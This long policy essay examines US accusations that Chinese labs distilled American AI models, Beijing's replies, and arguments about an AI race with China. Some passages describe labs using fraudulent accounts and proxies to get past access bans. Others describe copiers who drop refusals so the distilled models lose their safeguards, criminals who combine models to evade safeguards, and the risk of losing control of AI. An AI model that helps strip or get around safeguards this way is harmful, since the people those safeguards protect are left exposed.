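The American market fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most. In January 2025 investors sold chipmakers, reasoning that the world would need fewer chips if a lab could build and run good models so cheaply. DeepSeek had put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research, while Stanford's AI Index estimated $79 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Demand for chips kept growing, and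 Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

Kimi K3 was much less of a bargain. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used more tokens, so running the whole Artificial Analysis index on it cost $2,437, compared with $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga suggests that investors saw K3 as one more credible supplier at the existing price, which hurt small labs with little else to sell. Alibaba, which has a large business beyond its models, lost only 0.7 percent. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of the most copying, lost far more that July than any American company in the study.

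These figures give little support to the idea that Chinese releases have badly damaged American labs, but they are too crude to rule it out. Both windows fell in earnings season, when share prices move anyway because companies are publishing their results. The July window also overlapped with a wider revaluation of semiconductor companies and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga did not adjust for any of this and calls the results descriptive, not causal. Share prices also respond only to news, so they would not reflect a loss that investors already expected.

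Sales may be a better guide than share prices. Taboga estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many providers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew almost fortyfold, from 0.34 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week. But their share of total traffic fell from 64 to 23 percent, almost entirely after January 2026. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its customers probably care more about price than most. Some businesses outside OpenRouter have switched too. The start-up Lindy reportedly saved several million dollars by moving all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

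American labs are therefore losing market share even as their sales grow. Their sales might have grown faster without Chinese competition, but share prices and traffic figures don't show how much faster, or how much of the difference is due to copying rather than competition in general. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude's answers were used to train K3, and investors would have reacted to a strong rival however it was trained. Establishing harm from copying would require knowing which sales went to Chinese models that would not have been good enough without training on American models' answers.

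OpenAI seems less worried about price than its talk of free-riding suggests. At a product briefing in July, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that stopping distillation was ultimately "a technical question", and he disputed that Chinese models would undercut the company. Executives have an incentive to sound confident at such briefings.

### Hiding how well export controls work

R1 embarrassed supporters of export controls because a Chinese lab with restricted access to chips had apparently matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science. Many people concluded that clever engineering could make up for limited hardware.

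Supporters of the controls answer that Chinese labs also drew on American models. A contributor to Just Security argued that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies thinks that OpenAI's allegations contradict DeepSeek's account of its low costs and modest hardware. If they are right, DeepSeek's reported budget leaves out computing done on American chips in American data centres, and the controls may be holding Chinese labs back more than their test scores suggest.

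IAPS puts forward another version of this argument, that copying gets around the controls. Both versions can be true, but they give a government different reasons to worry. If copying hides the success of the controls, officials might abandon a policy that works, whereas if it gets around them, the policy is less effective than officials hoped.

Both versions of the argument depend on how much computing power a Chinese lab saves by training on American models' answers. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), a supporter of sanctions concedes that the public record "does not yet show how central" copying is to any particular lab. Without knowing how much computing power it saved, nobody can say how DeepSeek would have done with only its own chips and data.

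### Spreading capabilities without safeguards

Kratsios wrote that distillation campaigns allow foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* in the Washington Examiner. He added that they can undo the mechanisms that keep a model ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", two terms the administration had already used in its order against "woke AI". In its February letter, OpenAI raised a more specific worry about possible attempts to get past ChatGPT's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons.

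Safeguards can also be lost without anyone deliberately removing them. If the copier keeps thousands of useful answers about chemistry and discards the refusals, the student model learns chemistry without learning to decline dangerous requests. Its developer could add safeguards later, with extra work. OpenAI's complaint that Chinese labs were "cutting corners" on safety is closer to this kind of neglect than to deliberate removal.

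This matters more when the model being copied is more capable. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points to Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both of which the UK's AI Security Institute found to have rapidly advancing abilities to carry out cyberattacks on their own. This argument holds only if models trained on American models' answers pick up dangerous abilities and also refuse dangerous requests less often than comparable models trained without those answers. The comparison matters because users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, however it was trained.

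### Supplying authoritarian states and the world market

Copying is also said to strengthen the governments that advocates of "democratic AI" warn about. The supporter of sanctions in Just Security describes a "distillation cascade" in which a few Chinese labs extract capabilities from American models, then publish their weights and methods. Other Chinese labs adopt them, and the capabilities eventually reach the army and the intelligence services through military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use.

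The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) thinks copying is a greater threat now because AI may be about to speed up its own development. It says that each generation of American models that Chinese labs distil lets them "lock in gains". MiniMax already says that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. Amodei thinks such a speed-up could make the American lead durable, but CNAS fears that copying could let China benefit from it too.

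Mahmood told the House committee that Iran had recently attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI. The headline of the Washington Post article cited for this is about Chinese firms marketing intelligence on American forces, which is a different claim. Even if Mahmood's claim is accurate, no one has shown that the AI involved was copied from an American model. The military argument needs evidence that an army or security service uses a system with capabilities taken from an American model, and that the system would be noticeably worse without them.

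The commercial version of the argument is that copying could help China win users in other countries with abilities that American companies paid to develop. The White House believes that the country with the most users sets the standards. On 29 April Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, opened an investigation into the growing use of low-cost Chinese models. The committee's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax and linked the spread of their models to unauthorised distillation.

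Some of the users are American. On 31 July the two chairmen wrote to the delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese AI. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on China as *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that American firms may choose Chinese open-weight models for "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization". Chinese labs can offer low prices and customisation without copying anyone, so copying American models would matter to DoorDash's choice only if the Chinese models would otherwise not have been good enough for its purposes.

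## How the Chinese government and Chinese labs answer

Chinese officials also defend China by citing American users of Chinese models. On 22 July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Beijing first replied directly on 27 July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (Chinese Ministry of Commerce, 2026). The spokesperson noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models.

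The strongest version of the Chinese position is that distillation is a standard technique that no law forbids, that American companies use it on Chinese models, and that Washington began calling it theft only when Chinese companies became serious competitors.

### The ministries' replies

The July statement dismissed the charge against Moonshot as lacking evidence and legal backing. The ministry's spokesperson also argued that Chinese labs do original work, because their models come out very soon after American ones and some already lead the world in fields such as front-end coding. Kimi K3 had just become the first open model to top Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of how well models build web pages. Mahmood took the short lag as a sign of copying, but the lag alone is consistent with either explanation.

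On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Both ministries replied the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). She credited China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology and to open cooperation with other countries.

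The Commerce Ministry answered at greater length. Xinhua, the state news agency, summarized its response in English in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation "a neutral technical means" that companies everywhere use, accused Washington of protecting a monopoly in computing power, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It also offered talks, since the two presidents had already agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

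The full Chinese text, in 第一财经's *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控* (2026) ("Commerce Ministry responds to US AI distillation charges"), contains an argument that Xinhua left out. The ministry accuses some American AI companies of abusing a dominant market position by writing broad regional restrictions into their user agreements. It calls these *bawang tiaokuan*, or "overlord clauses", a common Chinese expression for terms that a powerful business imposes on customers who cannot negotiate. In the ministry's view, the American security agencies were using state power to support those clauses. This is the only part of either ministry's reply that addresses the complaint about evading access limits.

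The ministry's legal claim is partly right. No American statute plainly forbids distillation itself. In June, Representative Mike Lawler was still trying to pass a bill to close what he called a loophole in export-control law that lets China access sensitive technology through the cloud (Fortune, 2026). But a company that distills another company's model can still breach a contract or commit fraud, even if no law mentions distillation.

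Beijing offers much less support for its factual claim. In *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, Stan (2026) points out that the Foreign Ministry did not address the allegations against individual companies, the account of how they routed their requests, or the claim that teams shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. The Commerce Ministry's longer text does not address them either. The American translators of the July statement noticed that the ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models but defends distillation as common in both countries. These positions are compatible, since a defendant can deny an act and also argue that it would have been lawful. But they leave unclear whether Beijing believes that no copying took place or sees nothing wrong with it.

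### The talks in Chengdu

Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. In July, US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it did amount to such theft, a US official told Reuters in the report carried by AsiaOne. The Chinese officials made no concrete commitments. This account comes only from the American side, and China's Cyberspace Administration did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

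The offer may be worth little, because courts have not settled whether training on a competitor's output infringes the competitor's intellectual property. Until they do, Beijing could keep its word without acting against any lab. Still, the offer gives American negotiators a reason to raise cases that involve hacking or stolen credentials, which Chinese officials would find harder to describe as standard practice.

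### Fudan's reading of the dispute as technology control

A longer Chinese argument appeared in May in Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). The paper calls the dispute "a new round of technology controls", in which Washington extends its restrictions from chips and chip-making machines to models and algorithms.

They base this on how quickly American companies and officials came together. In early April, according to Bloomberg, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that they and Microsoft had founded in 2023 for safety research. The Kratsios memorandum, a Senate hearing and the first committee votes on new export-control bills followed later that month. The State Department also sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax,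 in which it told American diplomats around the world to raise the matter with foreign governments.

The commentators attribute the campaign partly to money. They write that training a frontier model in the United States now costs billions of dollars, and that the companies want the government to protect the return on that investment. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy treated the same incentive as a reason to prevent copying, so the two accounts differ over whether those returns deserve protection. The companies' commercial motive is a good reason to check their claims, but it does not make those claims false.

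Fudan's commentators also argue that distillation cannot replace the engineering behind Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's more efficient designs. Yet they expect American countermeasures to cause "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data" (training material written by models) in the short term and to make the late stages of training more expensive. They do not say whose supply would shrink, but the measures are meant to cut off Chinese developers. If those developers made little use of American output, losing it would leave no such gap. In the longer term, they expect the pressure to push developers into more basic innovation of their own.

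### What the accused companies have said

As far as Stan could tell on 10 September, none of the six companies in the advisory had publicly rebutted the specific claims against it. Some had earlier given partial answers to the general charge.

**DeepSeek** has given the most detailed account, though only of R1. *Nature* published the company's paper on the model in September 2025, with the referees' questions and the replies. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They said its base model was pretrained on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data deliberately added. But they acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

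This denial is specific, and DeepSeek made it under more outside questioning than most AI companies accept. But the referees did not have the training data and had to rely on the company's description of it. One of them, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples. He thought R1 probably did not need them, because other labs had got strong results by following DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method. The paper does not address DeepSeek's later models or Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers.

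DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that permits distillation, the practice it is accused of using on American models. Alongside R1, it released six smaller models that it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers.

**Moonshot** answered before the White House made its accusation. On 21 July 2026 Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, denied rumours that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and said that its improvement came mainly from original changes to the architecture. 李 (2026) reported the interview in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* ("Kimi K3 takes off, and Moonshot responds to the controversy"). Huang's statement does not rule out that Claude's answers were among the training data, because a lab can design a new architecture and still fine-tune the finished model on another model's answers.

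Even Dean Ball of OpenAI gave Huang some support. He attacked K3 because open-weight models reduce the returns on frontier research, but conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

The next day Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable using "a sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection (Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. That would have given Moonshot 15 days to research, distil, train and release a frontier model, which Xia joked would be a Guinness World Record (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

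Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 from the beginning on Fable's answers. Moonshot could still have used them in a late round of fine-tuning, which takes far less time than pretraining. The argument also depends on Moonshot having had no access to Fable before 1 July, and it doesn't apply to earlier Claude models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside the company also complained of a lack of evidence. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba bought in 2016. Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot.

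**Alibaba** has said less about distillation. It did not immediately respond to Reuters when Anthropic's accusation against it became public in June, and it had not replied to the state-run Global Times by the time that newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article relies on Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

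On 23 June, Alibaba sued the US Defense Department to get off a list of Chinese military companies. Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site, presented the lawsuit and the distillation dispute as a single campaign by Alibaba to fight back, but quoted no statement from the company about Claude. A win would remove Alibaba from the list but would not settle how it trained Qwen.

**MiniMax**, like DeepSeek and Moonshot, has no reply to Anthropic's February accusation in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (2026).

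### What Beijing wants from AI

Chinese officials describe their aims as sharing AI abroad and using it in industry at home. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan to win the AI race, the Chinese government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. The Chinese plan describes AI as a possible "international public good" and calls for open-source development, help for developing countries with computing and data, and a central role for the United Nations. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting AI become exclusive to a few countries and companies.

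This gives countries that cannot build frontier models a practical reason to prefer the Chinese offer, because they can download Qwen or DeepSeek and run it themselves. It also serves China's interests, since every country that builds on Chinese models enlarges China's AI ecosystem, and the White House wants those countries to build on American models instead. The plan also asks governments to respect one another's sovereignty, which would leave each free to decide how to use AI on its own citizens. Amodei, by contrast, would make limits on such use a condition of joining his coalition.

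At home, the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 aims to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life. It sets adoption targets for AI agents and new smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In January 2026 eight government agencies issued a package for manufacturing that includes support for training, fine-tuning and distilling models. Distillation suits factories because a small model trained for one job, such as spotting faulty parts, can run cheaply on local equipment. The larger model it learns from can just as well be Chinese as American.

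Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models. This weakens the claim that Beijing directs the copying, at least as far as published policy goes. It does not show that officials disapprove of the copying, and a factory's supplier could follow the policy by training a model on answers from either Qwen, which is Chinese, or Claude, which is American.

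Depending on answers from American models would, however, conflict with the self-reliance that Mao Ning praised. The Shanghai Jiao Tong University team that trained Qwen on answers from OpenAI's o1 warned in the same paper that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

### The double standard

The Chinese argument that has won the most sympathy in the West is about copyright. American labs trained their models on books, articles and code without asking the people who wrote them. Anthropic allegedly downloaded about seven million pirated books from "shadow libraries". In June 2025 a California court ruled that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the writers' claims over the pirated copies proceed. Three months later Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly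 500,000 works.

When Anthropic accused the three Chinese labs in February, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" Both Leiphone and the Fudan commentators quote him. Critics could make a similar charge against OpenAI, since it claims fair use of other people's work but restricts what customers may do with its models' output.

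Chinese critics add that Americans distil too. A lab that distils its own models, as Google does, is a weak example because it needs no one else's permission. The Fudan commentators have better examples in Alpaca and Vicuna, early chatbots from Stanford and Berkeley trained on output from OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI's terms already restricted using its output to develop competing models, but these were academic projects, and Stanford barred commercial use of Alpaca partly because of those terms.

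The Commerce Ministry says American companies have also disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. At least one recent case fits this description, though on a smaller scale. According to Fortune (2026), the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, released on 15 July.

Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its Composer 2 model directly on Kimi K2.5's downloadable weights. One of its founders admitted this only after developers found Kimi's name in the software's replies. Cursor later said about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

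Leiphone accuses Anthropic of secretly distilling Chinese models, because users found that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes introduced itself as Qwen or DeepSeek. This is weak evidence, since a model can pick up another's name from the many chatbot answers on the web. DeepSeek said its own base model might have absorbed OpenAI's answers in a similar way. If such slips were proof of distillation, they would also count against Chinese models.

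Anthropic replies that the Chinese labs obtained its output by deception. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and proxy services to get around its terms and its ban on sales to China. If that is true, their conduct differs from that of Thinking Machines or Cursor, which used a model that Moonshot had released for others to build on. Cursor did not need a false identity to get the weights, though it was slow to give credit.

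The answer works less well against the complaint about books. The California court treated what Anthropic did with the books separately from how it got them, and Anthropic now asks the public to judge Chinese labs by how they got Claude's answers. Anthropic itself got books from pirated libraries. The allegations in a lawsuit Reddit filed in June 2025 are an even closer parallel. Reddit says Anthropic scraped its users' posts against its terms and continued after saying it had stopped. If Reddit is right, Anthropic also ignored an owner's limits on access to get training data. None of this would excuse a Chinese lab that used false accounts, but it makes Anthropic a poor advocate for the rule it wants others to follow.

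The Commerce Ministry's complaint about "overlord clauses" addresses the deception. Some of the evasion happens only because Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to Chinese labs. But sellers can usually choose their customers. Even without the regional ban, the copying would break Anthropic's terms, which also forbid American customers to train competing models on Claude's answers.

The charge of fraud also fits only some of the people who distil American models. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers published a paper describing how they had used o1's answers, but Reuters does not report how they got access to the model. If they paid for access under their own names, they deceived nobody, though they may have broken OpenAI's terms.

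## The case against the race and against the word "democratic"

Some Western critics of the case for American-led democratic AI argue that its supporters exaggerate the race with China, and that talk of winning could push China to compete harder. Others object to the word "democratic", which they see as a way to sell American products.

### Is China racing?

How much a lead matters depends on what the race is for. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley see it as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities, might follow soon after. If the first country to build such a system could dominate the rest, a lead of a few months might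 be decisive. Others compare AI to electricity, which made many countries richer without letting the first adopter dominate the rest.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of a race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) had already raised the problem and looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage collaboration instead.

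Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. They say the country's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and they see no sign of a state effort like the Manhattan Project. They accept that a race to AGI exists, but say it is between American companies.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds detail from Chinese plans. The "AI+" policy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The March 2026 five-year plan mentions AGI, but only to say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI on the American pattern would require. The article's author wrote a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two accounts are not independent.

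Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expressed a similar view at the House committee's April hearing on Chinese copying, where Mahmood also testified. He said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI across manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services, and that AGI is not their goal. He described China as running several different races, in efficiency, adoption and physical machines such as robots. He also compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each.

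But an advocate of racing could use some facts in Chan's testimony. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. Chan calls the country's drive to make its own chips "Manhattan Project-like". He attributes the Chinese interest in efficiency partly to a shortage of chips and capital. If these shortages are the reason, China's present behaviour is weak evidence of what its government would do with more chips and capital.

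In an argument against a moratorium on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited Alibaba's $53 billion budget and its chief executive's roadmap to superintelligence as evidence that China would carry on if America stopped. Chan cites the same budget to show how far behind Alibaba is in spending. The figure is good evidence that one large Chinese company aims to build superintelligence, but not that the Chinese state has adopted that goal.

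### What the story has been used for

Critics also point to how often American companies mention China when they want public money or less regulation. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that his company would need billions of public dollars to compete with it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".

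OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House mentions China more than thirty times and, according to the publication Transformer, brings it up in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that framing policy around China has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation at home. Members of both parties use this framing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the method to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

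These companies don't all want the same thing, however. Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world, and Anthropic says it wins by keeping the best chips from China. A single lobby is unlikely to have invented the race to serve both. More likely, the rivalry is real enough for many people to believe in and vague enough for each company to use it to support its own requests. Transformer discloses an interest too. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also paid for research at the think tanks RAND and CSET, where researchers developed some of the ideas behind the Biden administration's chip controls.

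### How a belief can start a race

Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence would be dangerous for anyone who entered it. A country that raced might lose. Fear of a rival's sudden advantage could lead to war, perhaps over Taiwan and its chip plants. Developers in a hurry would also have less time to make sure that people could control their systems, and a loss of control would harm the winner along with everyone else.

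A simple game shows how two governments could understand all this and race anyway. Each government chooses to hold back on the most dangerous work or to race. The first number in each cell is the result's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, and only their order and spacing matter.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
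| **US races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both countries hold back, each gets the benefits of AI with time to make it safe, which is worth 10. If only one races, it gains power over the other but takes a larger risk of disaster, so it gets 8 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither dominates and the risk is high, so each gets 3.

Both governments prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. If Washington is certain that China will hold back, it should hold back too, because its payoff is 10 for restraint and 8 for racing. If it is certain that China will race, it should race too, because its payoff is then 3 for racing and 0 for restraint.

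In practice Washington can only estimate the chance that China holds back. If *p* is that estimate, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 5*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.6, so Washington should hold back above 60 percent and race below it. At 80 percent, holding back is worth 8 and racing 7. At 40 percent, holding back is worth 4 and racing 5. The choice changes because Washington's opinion of China does, even though China's intentions and the prizes in the table are the same in both cases.

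Chinese officials can make the same calculation. Suppose they start out 70 percent confident that America will hold back, which makes restraint worth 7 to them and racing 6.5. Then they read a White House plan that opens with "a race to achieve global dominance", and their confidence falls to 50 percent. Restraint is now worth 5 and racing 5.5, so they race. American officials see this and conclude that they were right about China. Both countries end up racing, and each gets 3 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had held back.

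This is what critics mean when they call the race self-fulfilling. Several contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a Cambridge anthology of June 2026, describe it that way, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. There is little evidence that American words have had this effect. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This single remark concerns the mood among specialists more than any decision by the state.

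There is better evidence that American actions have had such an effect. Chan testified that the chip restrictions of the first Trump administration and the Biden administration sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese system and led policymakers to prioritize self-sufficiency in chips. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but the controls gave it a much stronger reason to hurry. The controls may still have been worth it, since they have also slowed Chinese labs in the short term.

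### When racing is still rational

Supporters of racing can accept the table and still reject restraint. Policy documents contain what a government chooses to publish, and one that wanted to surprise its rival would not announce a plan for superintelligence. Intentions can also change faster than a country can build data centres. If Washington cannot check a Chinese promise, it may never become 60 percent confident, and then racing is its better choice even if China is sincere.

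Inspection could raise that confidence, but Rendall and colleagues concede that states might not accept enough monitoring to make it work. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave far more places to inspect. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) of Stanford's Hoover Institution saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries.

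The table may also be wrong. Suppose that racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, because victory brought so much power. The United States would then do better by racing whether China held back (12 against 10) or raced (3 against 0). Even if the two countries trusted each other, both would race and get 3 instead of the 10 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI contest as one. In its model, a country's security is its own capability minus its rival's, weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. A country that slows down alone to improve safety therefore becomes less secure.

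The disagreement is largely about how much a lone winner would gain and how bad a loss of human control would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) vary both, along with the gap between the countries and the uncertainty over whether anyone can build superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

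Their results fall into four groups. If governments think losing control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear losing control less than they fear the rival, both race, and this is most likely when the two are nearly level. In the range between these, the outcome depends on trust, as in the table above. Finally, a cautious leading country may pause while the one behind races to catch up. Opponents of a moratorium worry about this last result, which means that an American pause without a Chinese one could fail even if both governments behaved rationally.

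We cannot tell from the model which group describes the real world, because nobody knows how either government weighs the loss of human control against defeat by the other. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about losing control is rising, but they accept that the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited". Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and the one with Rendall.

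Another argument for racing is that a lead could make AI development safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by taking extra time to keep its systems under control. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead this way. They doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has promised dominance and shown little concern about controlling superintelligence.

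The critics are convincing on China's published aims, which are mostly about industry and adoption, but less convincing on what China would do if it had more chips or came to believe that AGI was close. That uncertainty is not a good reason to talk of dominance, because in both versions of the game a country that races does better if its rival holds back. Even a committed racer should therefore want the other side to feel secure. The exception is a lead so large that the rival gives up, which is what Amodei hopes his coalition can achieve.

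Chan recommends a middle course between racing and restraint. He wants the United States to stay ahead and keep its export controls, while the two governments consider common safety protocols and a channel for sharing information about suspicious use. He told the committee that criminals can already combine American and Chinese models to get past the safeguards on either one, so neither country can deal with the problem alone.

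### "Democratic" as a selling point

Criticism of OpenAI's phrase "democratic AI" began almost as soon as the company started using it in its marketing. On 7 May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries and defined democratic AI as the development and use of AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles". The next day, Altman told a Senate committee, "we want the whole world on the US stack", from chips to applications such as ChatGPT. Justin Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication on technology and democracy, compared the two statements in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* (Hendrix, 2025). He asked whether the company's plans would help democracy or only sell Silicon Valley's business model abroad "under a patriotic banner".

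The Intercept, an American news site, made a similar charge in June, in an article republished as QOSHE's *Whose National Security?* (2025). It found that OpenAI's March submission left "democratic values" largely undefined beyond being American. In 2015 Altman had spoken of AI "freely owned by the world", but the submission does not use the word "humanity". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that working closely with the US government was critical to the company's mission of benefiting all of humanity. The Intercept is not a neutral observer, because it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

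The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, since OpenAI had published its three principles in January. A bigger problem is that OpenAI, in its March submission, wanted partner countries to use AI "in line with democratic principles set out by the US government". This makes the US government the judge of what is democratic, including when its own conduct is in question.

The word could reasonably mean at least four things when people apply it to AI:

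- the makers work in a democracy;
- institutions that answer to citizens control the technology;
- the people and governments that use it respect rights;
- the public has a say in what companies build.

Researchers can test directly whether a model is willing to discuss politics freely, but that is separate from the four meanings above, which concern the people around the model. American AI does much better on some of those meanings than on others.

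### Makers in a democracy, customers elsewhere

American models easily meet the first standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in a country with competitive elections, and their staff can criticise its government. But the standard concerns only where a product comes from, so a French model would also meet it, as would surveillance software that an American firm sold to a dictator.

Two weeks after launching its new programme, OpenAI announced the first partnership under it: Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre to be built in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati company. The United Arab Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies without political parties, and its national security adviser chaired G42. In March OpenAI had proposed the freest access to American technology for countries that would use AI to give their citizens more freedom, and it is hard to see how the Emirates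 met that condition.

The strategic case for the deal is that if American companies refused, the Emirates could turn to Chinese suppliers, and Washington would lose whatever influence it gets from selling the chips. That may be a good reason to build the data centre, but it is an argument for American influence and would apply equally to any friendly monarchy. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, whom Hendrix quotes, warned that partnerships with states raise "serious questions about how to protect human rights against government demands".

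### Anthropic and the Pentagon

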